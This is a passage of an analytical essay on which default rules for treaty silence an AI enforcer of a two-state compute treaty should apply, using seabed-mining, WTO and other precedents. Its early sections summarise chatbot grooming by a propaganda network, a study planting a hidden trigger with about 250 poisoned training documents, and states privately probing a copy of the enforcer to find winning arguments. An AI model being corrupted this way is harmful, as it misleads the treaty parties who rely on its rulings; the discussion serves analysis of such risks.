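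Some tests have measured how propaganda affects chatbots, though none concerns treaties. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* mentions Russian actors who "groomed" chatbots. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers.

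Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the Pravda sites, mostly on obscure topics that reliable sources had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots were running into gaps in the available information, and that there was little evidence of successful grooming.

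This is less reassuring for treaties than for news. Almost no one would have written about whether merged models count under the compute treaty, so a few dozen planted law articles could make up most of what a model finds on the question.

State influence can also enter a model earlier, during training. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports on research in Nature, focused on China, into how state control of the media can influence what models produce. A separate 2025 experiment by Alexandra Souly and colleagues suggests that a large training set gives limited protection. They planted a hidden trigger in models of four sizes, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough for all of them, although the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish.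 Nobody has shown that it is equally easy to change a model's legal judgement on one treaty, but states would have far more than 250 documents to use.

A choice-of-model clause would stop either state from shopping for a favorable model, but it would also let both of them know which model to prepare for. If B can get a copy, it can try thousands of arguments in private and submit the one that succeeds most often. States couldn't test that many arguments on a human judge, but they might do something similar. In the *Introduction to the Symposium How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect International Law*, Deeks suggests that they could use AI to find hidden patterns in arbitrators' decisions.

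A and B could cut the enforcer off from the internet, give it only the sealed file, and have each side's engineers inspect its training data. They could also choose a model trained before the treaty talks became public. These measures would make the enforcer harder to corrupt, but neither state could be sure they had worked.

### When influence is worse than permission

A small model shows how much corruption it takes to make purposive gap-filling worse than a permissive default. The numbers are invented and only illustrative. Suppose that merging gains the state that does it 3 and costs its rival 5:

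- If both states may merge, each gains 3 and loses 5, so each ends at −2.
- If an impartial enforcer bars both, each gets 0.
- If the enforcer lets only one of them merge, that state gets 3 and the other gets −5.

A ruling can favour one state without naming it. For example, the enforcer might count merged models only if the developer planned the merger from the start, a rule that could apply to state A's laboratories but not state B's.

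The gap between winning and losing such a ruling is 3 − (−5) = 8, and this is the prize for influencing the enforcer. Economists often describe a fight over a prize with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If A spends *a* on influence and B spends *b*, A wins with probability

p = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here r measures how much spending affects the ruling. When r is 0, spending has no effect. When r is 1, a state that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely to win.

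A's expected result is −5 + 8p − a. It starts with the loser's −5, adds its chance of the prize, and subtracts what it spent. A will keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to 8p. If both states spend the same amount s, a little extra spending raises p at a rate of r / (4s), so they stop when

8 × r / (4s) = 1, which gives s = 2r

When the states spend equally, each has an even chance of winning, which pays 3, or losing, which pays −5. Each state's expected payoff is therefore −1 before spending and −1 − 2r after it. This is worse than the −2 each gets under permission whenever r is more than 0.5.

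| r | Chance of winning with double the rival's spending | Each spends | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 67% | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | −5 |

If spending twice as much as its rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 59%, both states would be better off letting each other merge. Spending needs only a modest influence on the outcome for this to be true. At r = 2, each state spends so much on the fight that it expects no more than it would get by surrendering, and above r = 2 the formula for spending no longer holds.

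The threshold depends on how harmful the activity is. If acting gains the doer g and costs the rival a larger amount c, swayable gap-filling becomes worse than permission when

r > 2(c − g) / (c + g)

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 27, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.6. A and B should therefore accept more risk of a corrupt enforcer when an activity the treaty doesn't name is very dangerous to the other side.

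The model assumes that the enforcer can always be swayed and always lets exactly one state act. If it could be swayed on only half of the questions and barred both states on the rest, then at r = 1 each state would spend 1 and expect −1.5, which is better than the result under permission. The model also gives the two states equal budgets and stakes, and leaves out harm to everybody else. It leaves out later deals too, although A and B might negotiate from −2 back to 0, as the naval powers partly did in 1930. Finally, it counts all spending on influence as waste, although some of the money would pay for honest legal arguments that help the enforcer get the answer right.

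### Charging for consent

If the enforcer prohibits whatever the treaty doesn't mention, it bars both states without a contest, but it also lets either one veto anything new. Suppose state B invents a harmless technique worth $900 million a year to its developers. State A would lose nothing by allowing it, but B would pay up to $900 million a year for permission, so A has a reason to refuse until it gets a share.

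States do bargain this way. NATO can admit a new member only if every existing member agrees. Sweden applied in May 2022, and Turkey delayed its approval for about twenty months. Turkey's parliament voted in favour on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government approved selling Turkey $23 billion worth of F-16 fighter aircraft and upgrades. Hungary was the last to approve, on 26 February, three days after agreeing to buy four Swedish fighters. Turkey also had genuine complaints about Sweden's treatment of Kurdish groups, and it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. The enforcer would have the same trouble with A, which could describe any demand for payment as a concern about safety.

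A state can also withhold consent without seeking anything in return. The London Protocol's amendment on carbon dioxide exports, adopted in 2009, is still not in force, mainly because most governments haven't got round to accepting it.

Asking for consent also reveals information. B would have to describe its technique to A's experts, and if those experts talk to A's developers, A could copy the technique while the application is pending. An independent panel could examine the technique instead and tell A only whether it is dangerous. The treaty could also require A to give a safety reason for each refusal, and let the panel reject inadequate reasons.

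A deadline would stop A from blocking B by not answering. If A didn't object within, say, ninety days, B could go ahead. But B could then submit three hundred applications at once and hope that A's experts miss the dangerous ones, so the treaty would have to limit how many applications can be pending. States have tried a similar deadline for deep-seabed mining, with odd results.

### The two-year rule

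Under the law of the sea convention, nobody may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction without a contract from the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's 36-member Council has to adopt the rules for mining, so states that oppose mining could prevent it by never finishing the rules.

A 1994 agreement contains a safeguard against this. Blanchard (2021), in *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation*, says the United States and other developed countries seem to have asked for it in case a few states on the Council blocked progress. If a state's company intends to apply to mine, the state can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If an application is pending when the Council misses the deadline, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan based on the convention and any provisional rules.

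Nauru, a Pacific island state, became the first to invoke the two-year deadline for deep-sea mining rules on 25 June 2021, on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). Engineering News' *Pacific island of Nauru sets two-year deadline for deep-sea mining rules* (2021) reported that NORI's parent, a Canadian company now called The Metals Company, was about to list on the Nasdaq through a merger. Loop Nauru reported that some critics suggested Nauru had acted to help the merger. Nauru said that investors needed certainty about the rules. The African states that opposed the move argued that two years was too short to agree on how to share the profits.

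The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note to the Council* (2023) sets out governments' positions as the deadline of 9 July 2023 approached. Most agreed that the Council could reject a plan after considering it, despite the words "shall" and "approve". They disagreed about whether it could postpone considering the plan. Some said that the convention gave it no power to do so, and one called a delay clearly unlawful. Others answered that the Council could defer any decision while it was still seeking consensus, or that approving a mine without environmental rules would itself breach the convention.

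A few governments went further and relied on the word "elaboration". The safeguard applies only if the Council has not completed the *elaboration* of the rules. These governments argued that the Council could finish elaborating the rules, postpone adopting them, and never trigger the safeguard.

A second default followed this one. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally sixty days, the plan counts as approved. Governments therefore argued at length about whether the commission had to make a recommendation.

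In March 2023 the International Seabed Authority's Council decided that it would have to consider a plan but could choose whether to approve it. It left open whether it could postpone the decision. The deadline passed with the rules unfinished, and in July the Council decided to return to the meaning of the safeguard if somebody applied. The Authority recorded in another decision that month that nobody had applied yet. The states thus had a written rule for missing rules, but that rule also had a gap, which they agreed to discuss later.

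More than three years later, there is still no mining code. The Council met in July 2026 and will resume talks in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. It also reports that many companies have slowed their exploration and blame the lack of rules.

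In 2025 The Metals Company bypassed the Authority by applying, through its American subsidiary, for permits from the United States, which never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. The permits would cover many of the same areas as the company's contracts with the Authority. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether this broke the contracts, and two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to a fair process. The Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years in the same month.

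In September, conservation groups sued over a US decision to certify The Metals Company's exploration application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

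Nauru's notice put mining at the top of the Council's agenda and gave the Council a date to work towards. It may also have helped a company raise money. But it was fairly weak leverage, since it produced neither a mining code nor a mine. The opponents could keep negotiating about the fallback just as they had about the rules, and the company's stronger threat was to leave for a country outside the treaty. B's developers could likewise move to a data centre in a third state, and no default for silence in the compute treaty would apply to them there unless B had also promised to control its companies abroad.

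An AI enforcer would have had trouble applying the two-year rule, because "consider and provisionally approve" doesn't specify whether to let the ships sail. A fallback for the compute treaty should be something the enforcer can apply without further talks, such as counting half of all further training if A and B have not agreed by a certain date.

### Refusing to finish

If the enforcer applies only agreed terms, B has no reason to agree to anything about further training. It can attend every meeting, ask for more studies and raise new objections while its data centre keeps running. A fixed fallback that takes effect on a set date only partly solves this, because a state that prefers the fallback to any likely deal will still stall until that date.

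The pro-defendant default can hold B to the terms B itself offered, so B's safest course is to offer nothing. In the earlier example, B's proposal to count further training beyond 5 × 10^25 operations let the enforcer act against a developer that went well past that amount. A delegation that understood the rule would not have made that proposal. Ben-Shahar's rule was meant to protect partial agreements, but it could lead well-advised states to keep any offers out of the negotiating record.

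B could also make unforeseen gaps look deliberate. At the last session before signature, its delegation might state that B accepts no limit on techniques the treaty does not name. If the enforcer treats every objection as evidence of disagreement, that statement would exempt merging and any technique invented later. The enforcer should therefore count only disagreements about a specific proposal.

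A better defence against empty offers is *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits one proposal and an arbitrator must choose one without changing it. An extreme proposal will probably lose, and a state that submits nothing leaves the arbitrator with only its rival's proposal. American baseball uses this method for salaries, and the tax treaty between the United States and Canada uses it for some disputes. If A and B had not agreed within two years on how much further training should count, each could submit a figure, and a panel of people could pick one. The enforcer would then apply a figure that at least one government had proposed, under a procedure that both had accepted.

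## Which rules for silence states have accepted

No government has had to choose a default for an AI enforcer, but governments have often written rules for silence into their treaties. Those rules, and how governments reacted when one went against them, give some idea of what A and B would sign.

### Joining a treaty and leaving it

States have agreed on defaults for treaties in general, and these vary by subject. A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude part of it for itself. Article 19 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) permits reservations unless the treaty rules them out or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Under Article 20, a party normally accepts a reservation if it does not object within twelve months.

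Under earlier League of Nations practice, if a treaty was silent on reservations, a state could make one only if every other party accepted it. The Genocide Convention had no clause on reservations, and in 1951 the International Court of Justice advised that a state could make one that fitted the convention's purpose. The Vienna Convention later adopted much the same test.

If a treaty has no clause on ending it or leaving it, Article 56 bars a party from leaving unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the party must give twelve months' notice.

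North Korea challenged this rule in 1997. On 21 August a United Nations human rights body adopted a resolution criticising its record. Two days later its foreign minister wrote that the country was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He called this self-defence and said no international rule on withdrawal could restrict it. No state had tried to leave the covenant before, according to Evatt's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*.

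The United Nations' *C.N.467.1997.TREATIES-10* (1997), a notice to the other parties, includes the reply from its lawyers. The covenant has no exit clause, but the optional protocol negotiated alongside it and the 1965 convention on racial discrimination both have one. The lawyers concluded that the negotiators must have left exit out on purpose. This was a bold inference, because they also noted that nobody seems to have raised withdrawal in any of the debates, so the gap looks at least as much like an oversight. But the inference made little difference to the result, because Article 56 applies the same rule to deliberate and unforeseen gaps.

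The Secretary-General took the view that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. In December the UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (1997) applied the same rule to the covenant. North Korea resumed reporting to the committee in late 1999, although it never formally reversed its notice, according to 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea’s Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021). So the default prevailed over a government that had openly rejected it, without anybody to enforce it. (Sending in a report is cheap, though, and doesn't show that a government respects civil rights.)

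Article 19 hardly matters for the compute treaty, because a reservation to a two-party treaty is in effect a request to renegotiate. Article 56 could matter a lot. Humphrey Waldock's early draft listed alliances, trade agreements and treaties on technical cooperation among those a state could leave, and the compute treaty has something in common with each. A and B shouldn't leave the enforcer to decide which of these the treaty most resembles. States rarely take that risk, and *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes exit clauses as pervasive.

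### Rules written for one treaty

Some treaties have their own clause for gaps. Article 59 of the law of the sea convention is one, and it applies to the waters in which Brazil and Italy disagree about naval exercises. Under it, conflicts over rights that the convention gives to nobody in those waters should be resolved "on the basis of equity", considering all the relevant circumstances and how important the interests are to the parties and to the international community.

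Article 59 is a rule for finding an answer, and somebody has to apply it. The convention lets states exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, and China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have all done so. Judges also seem to prefer other methods. The convention doesn't mention refuelling at sea, and in 2009 Guinea-Bissau seized a Panamanian tanker, the Virginia G, that had been refuelling fishing boats off its coast. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2014 that a coastal state may regulate such refuelling, because the convention gives it control over fishing. The tribunal interpreted the fishing articles to reach this result and did not weigh interests under Article 59.

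The United Nations sales convention of 1980, which governs many international sales of goods, uses a form of purposive gap-filling. Under Article 7(2), if the convention leaves open a question within its subject, a court applies the general principles on which the convention is based. If there are none, the court applies whichever national law governs the contract.

Article 78 of the convention entitles a seller to interest on late payment but gives no rate, because the delegations couldn't agree on one. Many courts find no general principle in the convention that sets a rate, so they apply national law. In two 1994 cases, an arbitrator in Vienna instead found a principle of full compensation in the convention and derived a rate from it. Tribunals can therefore reach different answers under the gap-filling clause, but the clause always provides an answer because existing national law is the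 fallback. A and B have no shared national law to use in this way.

States were much stricter when they created the International Criminal Court. Article 22(2) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. If a definition is ambiguous, they must read it in favour of the accused. This rule is close to a pro-defendant default, although it protects a person and doesn't depend on what anyone proposed in the negotiations.

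The same treaty has a looser rule for other questions. Under Article 21, judges can turn to international law, then to general principles drawn from national legal systems. In 2006 one chamber had to decide whether prosecutors could go over a witness's evidence with the witness just before the witness testified at a pre-trial hearing. The Statute does not mention this practice, and the chamber found no general principle that supported it, so it treated the silence as a prohibition and told the prosecutors not to do it. In 2013 another chamber of the same court treated the silence as leaving it discretion, and allowed the practice in the Kenyan cases under its general power to run a trial fairly and efficiently.

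A party that fears what an interpreter will infer from a treaty's silence can also have the point settled in advance. Article 8 of the Paris Agreement deals with loss and damage from climate change. Rich countries worried that it would support claims for money, so the conference that adopted the agreement in 2015 also decided that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation." Poorer countries got the separate article on loss and damage that they had wanted.

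An exclusion like this can stop an enforcer from finding a duty in one article, but it doesn't stop anyone from finding the duty elsewhere. Nauru and several other island states declared when they joined that the agreement did not take away their rights under general international law, and the Court's 2025 climate opinion left the ordinary rules on state responsibility in force.

### A default that its interpreters did not apply

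Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote a default for unclear terms into its Anti-Dumping Agreement. *Dumping* is selling goods abroad for less than at home, and a country harmed by it may add a duty up to the *margin of dumping*, roughly the difference between the two prices. When another member challenges such a duty, a WTO panel hears the case. Until recently, the panel's decision could be appealed to a standing Appellate Body.

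Under Article 17.6(ii), the panel first interprets the agreement by the customary rules set out in the Vienna Convention. If a provision then has more than one "permissible interpretation", the panel must uphold the duty as long as it rests on one of them. So the state that imposed the duty should win whenever the text is open.

The rule mattered most for *zeroing*, a method the United States used to calculate dumping margins. Suppose a product sells for $100 in its home market, and the exporter makes two sales in America, one at $80 and one at $120. The differences are $20 and −$20, so on average there is no dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the −$20 as zero, so it finds $20 of dumping on $200 of sales, a margin of 10%.

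The agreement never mentions zeroing. Several exporting countries had wanted the negotiators to ban it, and the United States maintained that it had never agreed to a ban. In cases brought by the European Communities, Japan and Mexico, three panels accepted zeroing in the annual reviews that fix how much duty importers owe. The Appellate Body reversed all three. The United States lost again in 2009 in *United States – Continued Existence and Application of Zeroing Methodology*, the eighth Appellate Body report on zeroing according to Prusa and Vermulst.

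One member of the Appellate Body wrote separately in the 2009 case that there were "arguments of substance made on both sides", but joined the ruling because "there must be an end to every great debate". The US trade representative's office (USTR) argued that if both sides had arguments of substance, zeroing rested on a permissible interpretation and should have been upheld.

That argument is strong, especially since three panels had read the agreement as the United States did. The Appellate Body answered that the customary rules exist to narrow the range of meanings, not to produce conflicting ones. An interpreter who follows the first step conscientiously usually ends up with one reading, and the second step then does not apply. Jung (2025) writes that the Appellate Body held to a single "correct" interpretation and so effectively dismissed the alternatives.

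Other judges have since applied the clause differently. In 2022 arbitrators standing in for the Appellate Body heard a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The First MPIA Award Is Out* (2022) quotes the panel's starting point, the traditional position that a second permissible reading must emerge from the customary rules themselves. According to Jung, the arbitrators concluded that a permissible interpretation need not be "correct" or "final". Less than two years later, the US Supreme Court ended a similar rule of deference to American agencies and declared that only the best interpretation is permissible. This came close to the position that the US government had objected to in Geneva, a parallel Jung notes.

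After losing disputes over zeroing, the United States continued the practice in annual reviews, and the Appellate Body found in 2009 that it had failed to comply with two earlier rulings (Hoekman and Wauters, *US Compliance with WTO Rulings on Zeroing in Anti-Dumping*). The United States largely gave up zeroing in those reviews in 2012. It also blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has not heard an appeal since 2019 (Pahis 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*).

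Zeroing was only one of the United States' grievances. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accused the Appellate Body of repeatedly failing to follow the text of the WTO agreements. Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* reports its defenders' reply that the text is often vague and that interpretation needs some flexibility. Even so, a powerful state had negotiated a default in its own favour, believed that the interpreter was ignoring it, and helped disable the interpreter. B could do the same to an enforcer by disconnecting it.

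An AI enforcer could easily repeat the Appellate Body's approach. If its instructions are to find the best reading and then check whether other readings are permissible, it will have already decided against the others before it checks them. The treaty should define "permissible" by a test that doesn't depend on the enforcer's own view. For example, A and B could each name three jurists before signing, and the enforcer could treat B's reading as permissible if at least two of the six accept it. B would win too often if its own nominees could supply both acceptances, so the parties might require at least one to come from A's nominees.

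### Opting in and opting out

Galbraith (2013) argues in *Treaty Options* that it matters a great deal whether a treaty requires states to accept a duty expressly or to reject it expressly. The difference would hardly matter if states simply weighed advantages against disadvantages, since either choice takes a one-page declaration.

One study compared treaties that offer the International Court of Justice as a judge of disputes. If a treaty says nothing about reservations, a state that wants to avoid the Court has to make a reservation on its own initiative, and 95% of parties stay under the Court's jurisdiction. If the treaty expressly lets states opt out, 80% stay in. If states have to opt in, about 5% do. When Hyvarinen summarised these findings for negotiators in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, only the Netherlands had opted in under the United Nations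 climate convention.

The effect on actual disputes is larger still, because both states in a dispute must have accepted the Court. A treaty with 100 parties has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs of states. If n parties accept, the Court can hear disputes within n(n − 1) / 2 of those pairs.

| The treaty's rule | Parties accepting, out of 100 | Pairs covered | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
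| No clause on reservations | 95 | 4,465 | 90% |
| Opt out | 80 | 3,160 | 64% |
| Opt in | 5 | 10 | 0.2% |

The wording explains only part of this. The Oxford research institute ELAC (2023) examined 239 treaties deposited with the United Nations and found that the type of clause depends heavily on the subject. Opt-in clauses cluster in environmental treaties, where states prefer to use regular reports and expert committees. Opt-out clauses are common in treaties on terrorism, corruption and trafficking, which mostly target criminals rather than governments. Negotiators may well write an opt-in clause because they already know that few states want the Court.

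Comparisons within one subject are more convincing. Galbraith found that states join optional protocols to human rights treaties much more often than they accept equivalent opt-in clauses inside a treaty. For example, about two-thirds of the parties to the civil and political rights covenant have joined its protocol on complaints by individuals, while only about a third of the parties to the racial discrimination convention have accepted the similar procedure in its Article 14. Hyvarinen relates this to *salience*, the tendency to act on what stands out, because a separate document is harder to overlook than a clause.

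The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants has both defaults. Normally, a ban on a new substance binds every party that doesn't opt out within a year. But a state may declare when it joins that such bans will bind it only if it opts in. Australia, India and China all did. Of twenty new substances, Australia has accepted none, India eight and China eleven, according to *Treaty Amendment Procedures*. The subject is the same for every party, but these states chose the opt-in rule, presumably because they expected to want it, so the numbers still reflect both the default and the reasons for choosing it.

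ELAC's survey found that disarmament treaties in its sample never give the Court or an arbitrator compulsory jurisdiction, even on an opt-in basis. They rely on reports and inspections, and a judge can hear a dispute only if both sides consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes slightly further by letting its organisation ask the Court for an advisory opinion, if the General Assembly authorises this. ELAC attributes the pattern to national security. To have a compulsory AI enforcer for a treaty on training runs, A and B would have to grant it a power that states have consistently refused to give human judges in this field, and no choice of default removes that problem. The pattern does suggest that they would sign only if the enforcer had no authority beyond the treaty's text.

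### Listing what is in or what is out

Trade agreements on services use two kinds of list. With a *positive list*, a state opens only the sectors it names, so silence about a sector leaves the state free to restrict it. With a *negative list*, the state opens every sector except those it names, so silence commits it to opening the sector. A 2015 post on the law blog Opinio Juris treats this as the same kind of choice that Galbraith studied, and raises the question of whether negotiators notice how the form of the list affects them. The effect is hard to measure because governments that want open markets tend to favour negative lists.

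Two large states have been held to more than they said they meant to accept under a positive list, although such a list should be the safer choice for a cautious state. The United States listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" in the 1990s. Antigua, home to many online casinos, argued that this included gambling, and the Appellate Body agreed in 2005. The United States said that it had never meant to open that market, and began the procedure for withdrawing the commitment in 2007. China listed the distribution of sound recordings when it joined the WTO in 2001. It argued that this meant physical products such as discs, since selling music online was barely a business at the time. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that the words were general enough to cover technology that came later. A state that lists a broad category has therefore also accepted some of the later technology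 that fits it.

The 2016 trade agreement between Canada and the European Union uses a negative list, which would normally bind them on every new service. But under an annex, several of the main duties don't apply to services too new to fit a 1991 United Nations classification. Where possible, a party must notify the other before it restricts such a service in a way the agreement would otherwise forbid, and either can ask for talks on bringing the service under the agreement. This is the closest existing model for merging because it uses a fixed date and a published list to identify unforeseen gaps, so the enforcer wouldn't have to guess what anyone had foreseen.

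### Rewriting after a loss

States respond to rulings they dislike, though usually after the harm is done. Most investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government for breaking broad promises such as "fair and equitable treatment". Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found that developing countries kept signing these treaties with little thought for the risk, and became more cautious once a company had brought a claim against them. Mark Manger and Clint Peinhardt compared the wording of such treaties and found that it became more precise as governments learned from disputes. Governments also copy one another's model texts, which may explain part of this trend.

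Canada, Mexico and the United States responded unusually quickly when tribunals gave a broad meaning to "fair and equitable treatment" in their free trade agreement. In July 2001, the three governments issued a binding interpretation that tied the phrase to the minimum standard in customary international law. The United States wrote this narrower meaning into its next model treaty, in 2004. But the world has roughly 3,000 investment agreements, and many of the older ones still use the original wording.

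The Marshall Islands sued Britain over nuclear disarmament without giving it formal notice. Britain's general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction had no rule on notice. Britain won, but it responded to the case in 2017 by adding a requirement for six months' written notice of any claim. ELAC points out that Britain could use those six months to avoid any case, because it can also change its acceptance with immediate effect. Latvia copied the clause in 2019.

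### Do penalty defaults work between states?

A penalty default is supposed to make parties write the term before anything goes wrong. In Ayres and Gertner's theory, parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because the one who knows more would lose by speaking. They illustrate this with *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill in Gloucester stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier was late delivering the broken shaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, which the carrier could not have foreseen.

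Suppose most customers would lose £10 from a late delivery and one would lose £500. If the carrier owed each customer's full loss by default, that one customer would keep quiet, pay the ordinary price and be covered for £500. If the carrier owes only the foreseeable £10, the default disadvantages the customer who knows about the larger loss, and they have to mention it to get it covered. The carrier can then charge more and take more care.

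The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law has no true penalty defaults and that the standard examples have simpler explanations. For instance, a court may refuse to supply a missing quantity just because it has no good way to work one out.

In the compute treaty, let c be what it costs B to raise merging during the talks, since A would learn of its plans and might demand something in return. Let L be what B would lose if a penalty default later counted its merged models against the cap, and q the chance that the enforcer applies that default as written. B should speak up only if

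qL > c

If L is 10 and c is 3, B speaks up when it thinks the probability q that the enforcer will follow the written rule is above 30%. The zeroing disputes suggest that q can be very low. If B expected to persuade the enforcer not to follow the rule, it would give the enforcer no information, however harsh the written default is.

The other evidence supports the theory only modestly. States do write exit clauses, as the theory predicts, because Article 56 would otherwise keep them bound. But an exit clause is a standard term, so a state reveals no private information by asking for one. In the investment treaties, governments replaced an unwelcome default after learning from a claim what it meant, whereas the theory assumes they foresee its effects. In the American gambling case, the penalized government had also overlooked the point, so it had nothing to reveal. And if states tend to keep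 whatever default they find, as Galbraith's figures suggest, a harsh one may just stay in place and do harm.

Her figures mostly describe governments deciding whether to file a declaration, often years after the talks ended. Negotiators of a two-party treaty are far more attentive, and A and B could ask the enforcer what it would do with each omission. A penalty default would probably work better on them than on the hundred or more parties to a human rights treaty. It would work best if the treaty omitted a technique that B's engineers already had in the laboratory.

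### One treaty, several defaults

A and B don't have to choose a single default, since the Vienna Convention and the Rome Statute both set different defaults for different questions. The compute treaty already needs one rule for the states and another for the enforcer. It could also attach a rule to each article, using kinds of rules that states have signed before.

| Open question | Rule for silence | Existing model |
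|---|---|---|
| Does a technique missing from an agreed list count towards the cap? | Not yet, but the state must give notice and hold talks | EU–Canada annex on new services |
| Does unclear conduct fall within the definition of a breach? | Take the reading that favours the accused state | Rome Statute, Article 22(2) |
| How should an inspection work in practice? | Apply the principles behind the inspection article, then a named backstop | Sales convention, Article 7(2) |
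| May the enforcer use a power the treaty doesn't list? | No | Disarmament treaties, which give judges no compulsory jurisdiction |
| May a party leave? | Yes, after a stated period of notice | Ordinary exit clauses |

The first rule is weaker than A would like, because B's merged model would be running while they talked. A could ask for a short pause during the talks, but the annex on new services does not provide for one, so B might want something in return.

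Further training needs its own clause, because both sides know about it. The Paris decision suggests one that B could sign, stating that the cap provides no basis for counting further training. A could sign it too if the next sentence preserved its right to object and to respond by lawful means outside the treaty, much as the island states preserved their claims. The enforcer would then have an express instruction to stay out of the matter. Like the poorer countries in Paris, A would also have a concession to trade, perhaps for more inspections.

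Having several defaults also lets the parties argue about which one applies. Suppose B replaces its electricity meters with a model that the enforcer can't read. A would say this is a question about how inspections work, so the enforcer can apply the principle behind the article and demand a readable meter. B would say that making this demand is a power the treaty doesn't list. Each would be relying on a rule that both had signed. The treaty should therefore rank the defaults, and the ban on unlisted powers should come first for anything that would shut down a data centre. A demand for a readable meter can safely follow the inspection rule, because B loses little if the enforcer is wrong.
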